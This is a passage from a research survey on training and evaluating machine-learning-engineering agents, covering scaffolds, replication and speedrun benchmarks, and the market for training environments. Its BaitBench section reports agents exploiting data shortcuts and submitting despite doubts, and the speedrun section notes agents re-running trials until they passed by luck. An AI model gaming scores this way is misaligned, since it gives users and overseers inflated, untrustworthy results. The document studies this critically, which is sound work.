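A scaffold can also keep an agent on its first good idea. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's set-up, every round starts from the best program so far. Models working alone spent 80 to 99 per cent of their time in stretches of at least 20 rounds without improvement. For a team of five small models, the figure was 66 per cent, but the team wrote five times as many programs, and its results were not significantly better than those of the best small model alone.

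Instructions can also push agents towards the same few methods. The prompt in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) includes a score to beat and an instruction to limit the computation used in training, for instance by using only some of the rows. This favours methods that do well quickly. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) found that the idea-generating stages of automated research systems produced the most feasible ideas of those it measured. In one system, these ideas were also the least original.

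### Experiments that could separate the causes

Comparing o3 in two scaffolds isolates the effect of the scaffold. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a researcher would keep the scaffold fixed and count the methods chosen by versions of one model saved before and after that training. Isolating the effect of competition-style practice would also require a version trained for equally long on ordinary coding, as in the four-version experiment proposed for measuring transfer. The count would take little compute, because nobody has to run the drafts to see which methods they use. Five drafts for each of 22 competitions come to only 110 short programs per version.

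The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate, since few developers would pretrain a model twice just to leave out Kaggle write-ups. An easier test would use tables designed so that the popular method fails. For example, ordinary boosted trees cannot continue a rising trend beyond the values in their training data, while a simple linear model can. If a model chose boosted trees for such data even before reinforcement learning, pretraining would be the likely cause. If it started doing so only afterwards, the likely cause would be reinforcement learning.

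No published study appears to have isolated the effect of competition-style training on agents' choice of methods. *MLExpert* would be a good candidate for counting which methods a model uses before and after such training. After training on Kaggle-style tasks, its model won medals in 72.7 per cent of attempts on MLE-bench Lite in its own scaffold.

### When a stock method is enough, and when it fails

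Experts use stock methods too. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026) examined 454 Kaggle solutions to language tasks and found that 72.9 per cent combined several models. Starting with a familiar method is sound engineering because it quickly shows what score is easy to reach. A more elaborate idea has to beat that score to be worth the effort.

The results of *1GC-7RC* are consistent with this. When the task was to train a small language model, three agents chose a more modern design, while the other four kept older defaults and tuned them more carefully. The first three had the lowest overall scores across the seven tasks. However, they also ran on different language models from the other four, so the design they chose may not explain their low scores.

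*AdaPRA* (2026) describes a competition on predicting used-car prices in which an agent needed only a better version of its usual method, boosted trees. The agent submitted the same LightGBM program in its first two attempts and did better than only about 10 per cent of entrants. A second AI system then pointed out the repetition and noted that every model the agent had finished training was some form of boosted tree. The agent's next successful model also used boosted trees, but it reduced the estimated error by about 5 per cent and did better than about 80 per cent of entrants.

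The routine fails when the labels do not mean what the agent assumes. Suppose a hospital wants to predict how long patients will survive, using data from a 12-month study. Half the patients died after 6 months, and the others were still alive when the study ended and lived another four years. The data table lists 6 months for the first group and 12 for the second, an average of 9, while the true average is 33. A boosted-tree model that fits the table perfectly will predict far too short a survival time, and testing it on held-out rows will not reveal the error, because those rows have the same fault.

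Statisticians call the second group's outcomes censored. Boosted trees can handle them with a training objective designed for such data, so the skill lies in noticing what the column records. Reviewers for *Auto-MD-bench* found that 8 of 79 valid submissions handled censored outcomes incorrectly. Most agents got this right, which suggests they do more than apply a routine blindly.

### BaitBench: optional shortcuts

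Score-driven training may also strengthen agents' habit of accepting a higher score without checking whether the improvement is real. *BAITBENCH* measures this habit with three kinds of artificial data table. Two contain a real pattern and an optional shortcut, which comes from overlap between the training data and a public test set. This shortcut raises the public score but does not help on a hidden test set. In the third kind, the labels are random, so an honest agent should report that it found no signal.

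Seven agents each attempted 180 tasks, half of them with a prompt that warned against relying on such shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each final solution was reward hacking. The table shows the percentage of runs they classified as reward hacking.

| Agent's model | Ordinary prompt (%) | Prompt with warning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9 | 65.0 |
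| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2 | 37.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| *All agents* | 60.2 | 54.0 |

Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8 per cent.

The rates for the two tables with shortcuts were 82.5 and 72.5 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent for the coin flips. Even without a shortcut, repeated testing can produce a misleading score. The smallest tables have 20 public test rows. A random guesser gets at least 14 of them right about 6 per cent of the time, so there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent guessers will reach 70 per cent accuracy. Agents took shortcuts less often when they had more data. The overall rate was 70.7 per cent on tables of 100 rows and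 47.9 per cent on tables of 100,000.

In most of the runs that both judges flagged, the agent had recognised the shortcut or questioned its method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its approach was valid in 34.7 per cent of its flagged runs but submitted the solution anyway.

The judges' broad definition of reward hacking includes ordinary optimisation that ends up relying on the shortcut. The only goal in the ordinary prompt was the best score, so part of the 60.2 per cent may reflect agents following instructions. The 54.0 per cent with the warning is harder to excuse. The judges seem fairly reliable, since a language model from another developer reviewed the runs and flagged 59.5 per cent, close to the judges' overall average of 57.1. All the tasks use artificial tables, though, so the rates may differ on real data.

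*BAITBENCH* tests finished agents, so its results cannot show whether training on competitions caused this habit. Running the benchmark on the Kaggle and coding versions from the proposed transfer experiment would help answer that.

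## Paper replication and speedrun tasks used for both training and testing

In a paper-replication task, an agent gets a machine learning paper and has to write and run code that reproduces its results. This is closer to research than a Kaggle competition because the agent has to use the paper's method rather than whichever method scores best. Researchers built these tasks as tests, but the tasks also work as training material, and one company has trained an agent on hundreds of them.

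### How PaperBench grades a replication

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) builds its tasks from 20 prominent papers from ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. The agent gets a paper and a note of clarifications from the paper's authors. It has to write all the code from scratch, including a script that runs the experiments. It may browse the web but not open the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The team found 10 violations of this rule in 646 runs and scored those runs zero.

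When the agent finishes, the evaluators run its script on a fresh machine and grade the outcome with a rubric, which took several weeks per paper to write with one of the paper's authors. The rubric is a tree. Its top item is the replication of the whole paper, the branches are the paper's contributions, and the leaves are requirements that a submission either meets or fails. Some leaves ask whether the right code exists, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total. Each item above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores below it:

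score = Σ w_i · s_i / Σ w_i

PaperBench gives credit for writing and running code as well as for matching results, so its score is not the share of findings an agent replicated. Suppose a paper has a main experiment with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1, and each has one equally weighted leaf of each type. If the agent writes and runs the main experiment but gets the wrong numbers, that branch scores 2/3. If it only writes the code for the minor experiment, that branch scores 1/3. The total is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3) / 4, or 58 per cent, although the agent reproduced no result.

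A human expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so a language model, o3-mini, judges each leaf for about $66 per attempt. Starace and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones using F1, which penalises both false passes and false failures and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The judge scored 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing.

At launch in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best score in the main set-up, 21.0 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2. With a different scaffold, which stopped agents from finishing early, o1 scored 24.4 per cent and Claude 16.1. On three of the papers, machine learning PhD students and graduates scored 41.4 per cent after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6. o1 was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour.

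These scores come from models that developers have long since replaced. Later scores are easy to misread because PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, that grades only the code and never runs it. o1 scored 43.4 per cent on Code-Dev, and results on the two versions correlate only weakly. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) tests agents on a small subset of Code-Dev, so its results are not directly comparable with those from the full benchmark.

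*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and applies a stricter standard. It takes 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another machine learning conference, and sets one central result from each as the target. For one paper, the agent has to reach an accuracy of 79.42 per cent, within a tolerance, at classifying satellite images. A language model checks the logs to confirm that the number came from an experiment the agent actually ran. The table shows the best of four agents for each group of papers.

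| What the authors released | Papers | Reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41 |
| Code and data | 33 | 27 |
| Data only | 33 | 15 |

Salunkhe and colleagues note that a model is less likely to have trained on a paper's code if the authors never released any. But the low rate in the last row does not isolate the effect of training on the code, because writing the method from scratch is also more work. The four agents ran on relatively cheap models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so stronger ones may do better.

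### Turning papers into training tasks

A paper with public code supplies most of what a training task needs. The published number is the target, and the paper's evaluation script checks whether the agent has reached it. *RECLAIM* used an automated classifier to examine 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The classifier could fully verify 687, of which 77 per cent came with code and data. If the same shares hold for all 3,414 papers in its collection, a single conference yields about 1,800 candidates, though many would need too much computing time for reinforcement learning.

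Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for training environments, has offered bounties for environments built from paper reproductions and from popular evaluation suites. (Mechanize, a company that sells environments, uses the term "replication training" for the copying of existing software rather than papers.)

The clearest published case of such training comes from the company Inherent. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes 310 tasks built from 100 papers without handwritten rubrics. A language model finds a results figure in a paper and blacks it out. The agent has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to recreate the figure by running the experiment, usually at a smaller scale. Another model writes a rubric without access to the original figure. A judge based on GPT-5.5, which is given the original, scores the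 attempt on five criteria: similarity to the figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, use of the computing budget and scientific integrity.

The agent, called Faraday, is a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B that can hand coding work to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The training method is GRPO with a change that addresses a weakness of the plain version, which credits every step of an attempt equally. The judge gives each turn k a weight u_k, scaled so that

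Σ u_k · n_k = Σ n_k

where n_k is the number of tokens in the turn. Training multiplies the advantage of every token in the turn by u_k. If an attempt has a decisive turn of 100 tokens and a routine one of 300, weights of 2 and 2/3 give the two turns equal credit without changing the total.

The 242 training tasks came from machine learning papers and the 68 held-out tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, such as chemistry. Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 73 per cent of the training tasks and 60 per cent of the held-out ones. Three equally good agents would each lead on about a third of the tasks. Before training, Faraday's model, in the same scaffold and also with access to Codex, was the weakest agent in the comparison. Falck and colleagues spent 24 rounds revising the prompt for Codex alone, but this made little difference.

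So the gains extended to papers outside the training set, even in other fields. However, the held-out tasks had the same format, time limit and judge as the training tasks, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that judge scores highly. The judge ranked only about 60 per cent of pairs the same way as human experts (Kendall's τ of 0.19), while two humans agreed with each other on 65 per cent (τ of 0.30). The researchers chose tasks for this comparison on which the judge disagreed with a simpler one, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be better.

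In another check, experts preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases, but the judge had already given Faraday a strong lead in all 41. Falck and colleagues say this check cannot show whether people prefer Faraday on average.

Some of the differences they found by reading the attempts do look like better science. One task concerned a game-playing agent that learns skills and reuses them on new problems. Faraday ran the learning phase, while the best Claude attempt supplied a ready-made library containing the skills needed for the test.

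*RECLAIM* would be a good independent test because it checks a number instead of judging a whole attempt and already includes Qwen3.6-27B. The untrained model would also need access to Codex, because otherwise Faraday's lead could come from the larger model doing its coding.

### NanoGPT speedruns

In the nanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on a standard machine with eight H100 processors. The model's loss on a set of web text must fall below 3.28, which means that it gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 4 per cent. According to *Aster* (2026), the record had fallen from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds before Aster, an AI system, cut it to 95.2 seconds by making the program use the processors' memory more efficiently. The competition has also produced methods that are useful elsewhere, such as the Muon optimiser, which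 the developers of the large language model Kimi K2 adopted.

Each record comes with a program and a time that others can check. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) turns these records into 19 test tasks. In each task, an agent gets the program behind one record and tries to match the next, sometimes with a hint such as pseudocode or a short description of the improvement. The benchmark scores the agent by comparing the time it saves with the time the human record saved on the same hardware.

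The same material needs hardly any conversion for training, since the time or number of training steps can serve as the reward and the old records as examples to imitate. When Prime Intellect announced its hub, it listed speedrun environments among those it would be especially excited to see. It also uses the speedrun as a test and reports that OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows demand for both uses, but not that any of the models tested had trained on speedruns.

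Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents could change the optimiser and its settings, and had no internet access. They started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record stood at 2,600. The share of the gap an agent closes is

(3,290 − steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

To claim a result, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds, and the average across those runs had to be below the target by a safety margin. Prime Intellect added such rules because agents in earlier runs had repeated trials until they passed the statistical test by luck. Without these rules, reinforcement learning on a speedrun could reward agents for repeating trials in this way.

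| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of agent time | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 53.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8.1 |

The results differ partly because the models ran for different lengths of time. After one day, Fable 5 had closed 41 per cent of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36 per cent. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the best one if it looked promising, so the final figures show what a model can achieve rather than its typical result.

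GPT-5.5 had done much better a few months earlier. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), it and Claude Opus 4.7 worked for two weeks, and both beat a human result of 2,990 steps. Prime Intellect later suggested that agents in its previous experiments had focused too much on other people's public submissions, which is why it cut off internet access in the later test. That test also gave GPT-5.5 much less time, so losing access to those submissions may explain only part of its worse result of 3,234 steps.

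An agent cannot beat the public record by copying it, so Aster's 1.6 seconds are a real improvement to the program, however much the system had practised. A score short of the record can come from rediscovering known methods or recalling them. Even without internet access, Fable 5's training data could have included the winning methods, and Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run.

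Recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because almost all the models tried similar ideas. The better ones experimented more carefully, repeating borderline trials with several seeds and going back to rejected ideas after changing something else in the program. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad trial, or because their own code had crashed. This kind of care would be useful in most ML research. Reinforcement learning on speedruns could teach it, but could also teach how noisy this particular program is and which settings tend to work well. To tell these apart, an evaluator could test the agent on a speedrun that involves training a different kind of model and has no public history of records.

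### Research with fewer chances to rehearse

*ResearchGym* gives agents the data, grading script and older methods from five papers, but withholds the method each paper proposed. The agents have to devise their own methods to beat the older ones. A GPT-5 agent with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs.

That run's task was to explain the predictions of time-series models, and it beat the withheld method on the average of two measures. But even this success was mixed. The run scored 0.589 on one measure, compared with 0.448 for the best older method, but 0.525 on the other, compared with 0.573.

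The agent's own ideas varied little. In more than 20 runs on one task, about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, every method followed the same template. But a shortage of ideas was only part of the problem. When the researchers told the agent the core idea of the withheld method, it still fell short of the older methods on the tasks it completed. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not help either.

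*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a problem, a dataset and a metric from the research literature, but no starting code. In one task, the agent must predict how closely two sentences are related, and the published score to beat is 0.854. Agents beat the best published result on 4 of 20 tasks. The language models tested included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old by 2026. Most tasks require a file of predictions for hidden test labels. An agent trained on Kaggle-style tasks would know this format well, so the work would be unfamiliar mainly in its subject and difficulty.

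Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, departed furthest from the benchmark format. They used the research questions from two papers that were not yet public, so no model could have seen the answers. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tabular data no longer resembles a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for graphics processors to answer each question and write a conference paper. The original authors then reviewed the results.

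The agents searched the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for problems such as a bug in the scaffold. But they did the science badly. The agent working on personalities had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five. Both agents rejected promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and kept the same approach. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

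The study has only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures.

### How far the results are comparable

| Work | Main model | Limit per attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect, speedrun | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best run took 3 days | Closed 39.4% of the gap to the record |
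| *ResearchGym* | GPT-5 | 12 hours, $10 | Beat older methods in 1 of 15 runs |
| Lupidi and colleagues | Several older models | 24 hours | Beat the best published result on 4 of 20 tasks |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 days, $3,000 | Both papers rejected |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted both the speedrun and the unpublished questions, which makes this the most useful comparison. Both models closed more than a third of the gap to the speedrun record, but neither produced an acceptable paper on the unpublished questions. Because the same models attempted both tasks, the difference can't be explained by a weak model. This is good evidence that success at a speedrun does not guarantee success at open-ended research.

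These results are much weaker evidence that practice caused the difference. Closing 39 per cent of a gap may be easier than writing a paper for a leading conference, and there is no common scale for comparing the two. The speedrun also gives an agent a numerical result after every experiment, and Prime Intellect instructed the agents never to stop. In the other study, the agents had to decide for themselves when an idea had failed and when the paper was good enough.

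*ResearchGym* does let the agent run the grading script and see its score at any time, and GPT-5 still did poorly. But GPT-5 is an older model, and its budget was $10, compared with $3,000 for the unpublished questions. Money was probably not the main obstacle on the unpublished questions, because both Opus agents left more than half of their budget unspent.

Agents also stop early on familiar work. Failed attempts in *RECLAIM* used an average of 29 per cent of their computing budget, and most models in PaperBench often stopped early. Replication tasks that reward a finished result may be useful for training agents to persist.

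Falck and colleagues show one way to vary familiarity while keeping the model, budget and format the same. They made two new versions of each of ten of their replication tasks, one with a different dataset and one with a different claim to test. None of these 20 tasks had a published answer, and Faraday outscored Codex on 19 of them. The result is only suggestive, because their judge had never been checked against human opinion on tasks of this kind. The design would also work for speedruns and *RECLAIM*.

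The gap between speedruns and open-ended research may matter little to some employers. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the development of leading AI models depends on open-ended research and how much on improving results on well-defined measures. An agent trained on speedruns could be valuable for improving those results even if it cannot choose a research question.

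## The companies that sell training environments to AI developers

Most of the experiments described so far trained agents on fewer than a thousand tasks, but commercial developers use far more. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026). MiniMax used hundreds of thousands of environments to train its M2.5 model, according to an online guide by adithyask. Developers can produce some tasks automatically from public code, but they also buy tasks from companies that build them. The contracts are private, so outsiders know about this trade mainly from interviews, press reports and the sellers' advertising.

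### Sellers and buyers

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for their account of the trade in early 2026, nine by call and the rest in writing. Many sellers are specialist start-ups. Kourabi and Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted more than 35 in January 2026, almost all with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers. Larger sellers include Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data. One founder told Barber and Denain that these firms' main advantage is their workforce, because they can staff a big project faster than a developer could hire for it. Developers also build environments themselves, and another founder reported seeing substantially more of this recently.

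Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic worked with more than a dozen environment companies and was often a start-up's first customer. They estimate that OpenAI used fewer vendors but spent more on data overall. Research teams at Google DeepMind made their purchases separately and particularly wanted coding and computer-use environments related to machine learning.

By late 2026 the larger sellers had grown and begun to buy smaller ones. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had copied hundreds of business programs for agents to practise in (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor had been one of Deeptune's customers. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double its October 2025 valuation, according to PYMNTS (2026, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*), though its business includes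 much more than environments.

The range of buyers has also widened. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk published by Sequoia Capital, a speaker from Mercor names Harvey, Sierra, Cognition and Ramp as customers, which all make AI products for particular kinds of work. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies at least nine American data companies that supply Chinese developers and puts these sales at about half a billion dollars. However, EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that this figure covers data labelling in general and that nobody has published a separate estimate for environments.

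### What the money buys

Barber and Denain collected these prices, including one for website copies that SemiAnalysis had reported:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 each |
| Unusually complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely |
| Copy of a website to practise on | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with one seller | often six or seven figures a quarter |
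| Exclusive deal | 4 to 5 times the shared price |

Much of the price of a task pays for an expert's time. Mercor's experts earn $111 an hour on average, according to company figures cited in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. At that rate, $200 buys less than two hours of work and $2,000 buys 18 hours, before accounting for review, software or profit. A task that takes an ML researcher a week to design would therefore cost more than the usual range.

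In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (Çelebi, 2025) repeats the report, but there is no public figure for what Anthropic went on to spend. The table below shows how many tasks that sum would buy if all of it went on tasks. The last column uses an estimate by the environment seller Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on.

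| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Computing cost to train on them |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5,000,000 | $12 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| $20,000 | 50,000 | $0.12 billion |

Training on a $200 task uses $2,400 of computing, twelve times the task's price. At that rate, 5 million tasks would need $12 billion of computing, which Anthropic could hardly have spent in a year. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for all of OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and OpenAI is the larger company. A developer with a large budget therefore has good reason to buy fewer, more expensive tasks, because a faulty task wastes the computing spent on it.

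Buying exclusive tasks would reduce the number further. If the usual price range of $200 to $2,000 is for shared tasks, an exclusive task at five times the price costs $1,000 to $10,000, and $1 billion buys between 100,000 and 1 million of them.

A much smaller purchase can still affect what a benchmark score means. Commissioning 75 new Kaggle-style tasks, the same number as in MLE-bench, would cost a developer $15,000 to $150,000 at ordinary prices, or $1.5 million at the rare top price. A large developer could therefore easily afford to imitate a benchmark's format, even if ML tasks cost more than average.

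### Mechanize and replication training

Mechanize wants to make tasks from existing software. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call this "replication training" in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, an essay on the company's website. The agent gets a detailed specification of a program and has to write one that behaves identically. A grader can then check the agent's program against the original. If the task is to copy an encryption tool, for example, the grader can run both versions on the same files and compare the outputs, so nobody has to judge whether the agent's code is good.

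Barnett and colleagues made the proposal because they think models currently practise on a small number of narrow environments and do badly outside them. They expect practice across thousands of varied environments to produce general ability, as training on huge amounts of text did for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice a larger training run would need by scaling up from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If each problem would take a person five minutes, that is 50,000 hours, or about six years of work without a break. This training used about 6 × 10²³ computing operations. With the same ratio of practice to computation, a run with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, comparable to the pretraining of a leading model, would need a thousand times as much practice, or about 6,000 years. They take 10,000 years as the likely order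 of magnitude.

Ten thousand years of practice is 87.6 million hours. If the average task would take a person 40 hours, a developer would need about 2.2 million tasks, which would cost $4.4 billion at the present price of $2,000 each. Tasks based on copying existing software could be cheaper, because the finished program already supplies the right answers. But Barnett and colleagues concede that thorough tests still take substantial engineering effort and that exact copying is unusual in everyday programming. They also doubt that such training would teach agents high-level management or planning outside software.

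The essay contains no experiment, and its publisher sells environments. *ML-Agent* offers a little support, since more training tasks brought larger gains on held-out competitions, but it used only nine tasks, far fewer than the thousands of environments the essay proposes. Mechanize seems to have started smaller than that. In September 2025 Çelebi described it as building a small number of detailed coding environments, offering engineers salaries of up to $500,000, and reportedly working with Anthropic.

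### Sellers of machine learning tasks

Preference Model is the clearest example of a company that specialises in ML work. It says that it aims to automate ML research engineering and that its founders worked on Anthropic's data team. In its job advertisement *Machine Learning Engineer, RL Environments* (2026), it asks for people who read many papers and can turn the papers' ideas into problems with checkable answers. Another listing is for engineers to build environments about kernels, the low-level programs that make calculations run efficiently on a processor. They would build these for "a specified model and difficulty distribution".

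Sellers aim at a particular model because a task's difficulty depends on which model attempts it. Chakra Labs, another seller, says in Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* that developers expect a model to succeed within five attempts on fewer than 30 per cent of occasions. If p is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, this means

1 − (1 − p)⁵ < 0.3

so p must be below about 7 per cent. With the minimum of 2 or 3 per cent that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted, this leaves a narrow window for a new task. One of them suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. Sellers therefore need a steady supply of new tasks, each pitched at what a current model can almost do.

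Other sellers offer ML tasks as part of a wider range. Prime Intellect sought nanoGPT speedruns for its public hub, and Surge AI's catalogue lists speeding up a training run as one possible goal of its command-line tasks. None of this shows which models were trained on such tasks, or on how many.

Many training environments for ML tasks are probably never sold. According to Barber and Denain, developers build environments in-house to avoid paying a seller's margin, to keep their training priorities confidential, and because they know some fields, such as AI research, better than any supplier does. A developer's engineers know which recent training runs failed and how someone fixed them, knowledge that an outside firm can only imitate.

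AI developers take the confidentiality of their data requests seriously. After Meta invested in Scale AI, then one of the largest data suppliers, several of Meta's competitors mostly stopped using it. Kourabi and Patel explain that they did not want Meta to see what data they were requesting. An outsider who studied every seller's catalogue would therefore still miss much of the training relevant to MLE-bench or PaperBench.

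### How the trade creates overlap

Sellers advertise how close their products are to benchmarks. In *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf*, Surge AI promises "published gains on public benchmarks" and offers coding tasks that it calls compatible with SWE-bench. It also has a product line named GDPval-Verified; GDPval is OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations. Huzzle, a smaller seller, describes its coding environments as "graded against SWE-bench". Chakra Labs compares a benchmark to the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and an environment to a book of practice questions.

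These are advertisements, and they can mean less than they seem to. A task may be compatible with SWE-bench simply because it uses the same file format, and nothing on these pages suggests that the sellers include test items. The advertisements are still good evidence of what sellers expect to attract customers. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, mentions claims from unnamed sources that some buyers purchase questions to climb leaderboards, but it gives no example.

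When sellers resell an environment, several models train on the same tasks. ChinaTalk notes that once an environment is built, supplying another copy costs almost nothing. If an exclusive deal pays four to five times the shared price, a seller with at least six customers earns more by sharing, while a start-up with two or three earns more from an exclusive deal. Shared products should therefore become more common as sellers grow and merge. Tasks also lose value as they age, which is another reason to sell them widely and soon. Chinese developers reportedly seek out products that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought, because these have already proved useful. Even under an exclusive contract, a seller can use what it learned to build a similar environment for another customer, according to ChinaTalk.

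Scores could be easier to compare if every developer trained on the same environment, because differences in preparation would matter less, as they did when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all their models the same practice questions. But outsiders do not know which developers have bought which environments. If two developers have a Kaggle-style environment and a third does not, the first two will score higher on the benchmark than their skill warrants, by an amount outsiders cannot calculate.

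Some firms make both tests and training tasks. Mercor publishes the APEX benchmarks, which score models on professional work, and since buying Deeptune it also owns the software in which models practise such work. Huxiu reports that Mercor's new research department covers evaluation, data and training. UniPat, a Chinese data company, has released SaaS-Bench, which has 106 tasks in 23 business programs. Mechanize announced itself as a developer of environments, benchmarks and training data. Dina (2026) writes in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs builds environments that "train and test AI agents".

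Companies have practical reasons to sell both training tasks and benchmarks, since both need the same experts and the same simulated software. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that people who create widely used benchmarks are probably the best at making training tasks. But the training and test tasks can then end up alike even if no test items leak. An accountant who writes 50 tasks for training and 10 for a benchmark is likely to plant similar errors in the spreadsheets and reward similar answers, so a model trained on the 50 would learn some of that accountant's habits as well as accounting. Having different people write the training and benchmark tasks would reduce this effect. A buyer could also test the model on tasks from a firm that supplied none of its training data.

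Sellers often do not know what happens to their products after delivery. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers divided their use between reinforcement learning and collecting model solutions, the founder said it would be hard to answer. A developer could buy an environment as a private test and later train on it without telling the seller. It may also alter what it buys, and Huxiu reports that a developer can turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by changing their form. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers save records of earlier practice and train later models on them, so a model may have learned from an environment that its developer stopped using a year before. Even a seller with perfect records could not list what a given model trained on, so a reliable comparison with a benchmark has to start from the developer's own data.

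### The case that buyers pay for useful work

A developer that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on environments only to move up a few public rankings would be wasting most of the money, because customers pay for agents that complete their work. On this view, training tasks resemble benchmarks because both imitate the same jobs, much as driving lessons resemble driving tests, and the resemblance is not a reason for suspicion.

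The market's growth supports this view. Barber and Denain identify enterprise workflows, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, as a major area of growth, and one founder expected them to "explode" during 2026. Later in the year, Scale AI's *RL Environments* described a simulated mobile game studio built from three years of a real company's records, covering 51 employees and ten software systems. Bespoke Labs also announced copies of whole firms, including their support tickets and chat messages. Even in coding, where tasks modelled on SWE-bench were common early on, one founder reported a shift towards environments where the agent uses engineers' project-management and code-hosting tools.

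Buyers have also become more careful. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers now calculate the return on their purchases, train models with and without a dataset to measure its effect, and blacklist sellers whose data is messy. Companies such as Harvey and Ramp have even less reason to pay for a leaderboard position, since their customers can see whether the product handles a contract or an invoice correctly.

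The argument is persuasive for office work, but it doesn't remove the problem of interpretation. A founder told Barber and Denain that developers favour tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. Requiring tasks to be quantifiable excludes much of the work that MLE-bench also omits, such as deciding what to measure. GDPval, APEX and SaaS-Bench now test enterprise tasks, and sellers can target them just as they targeted SWE-bench.

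Growth in expense reports is also weak evidence about ML engineering. The better argument for the developers there is that they use their own agents. OpenAI aims to have an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and an agent that could only win Kaggle medals would soon disappoint the researchers who worked with it. This gives developers a strong reason to buy or build tasks that teach real skill. They also have commercial reasons to want high public scores, and one set of tasks can serve both purposes.

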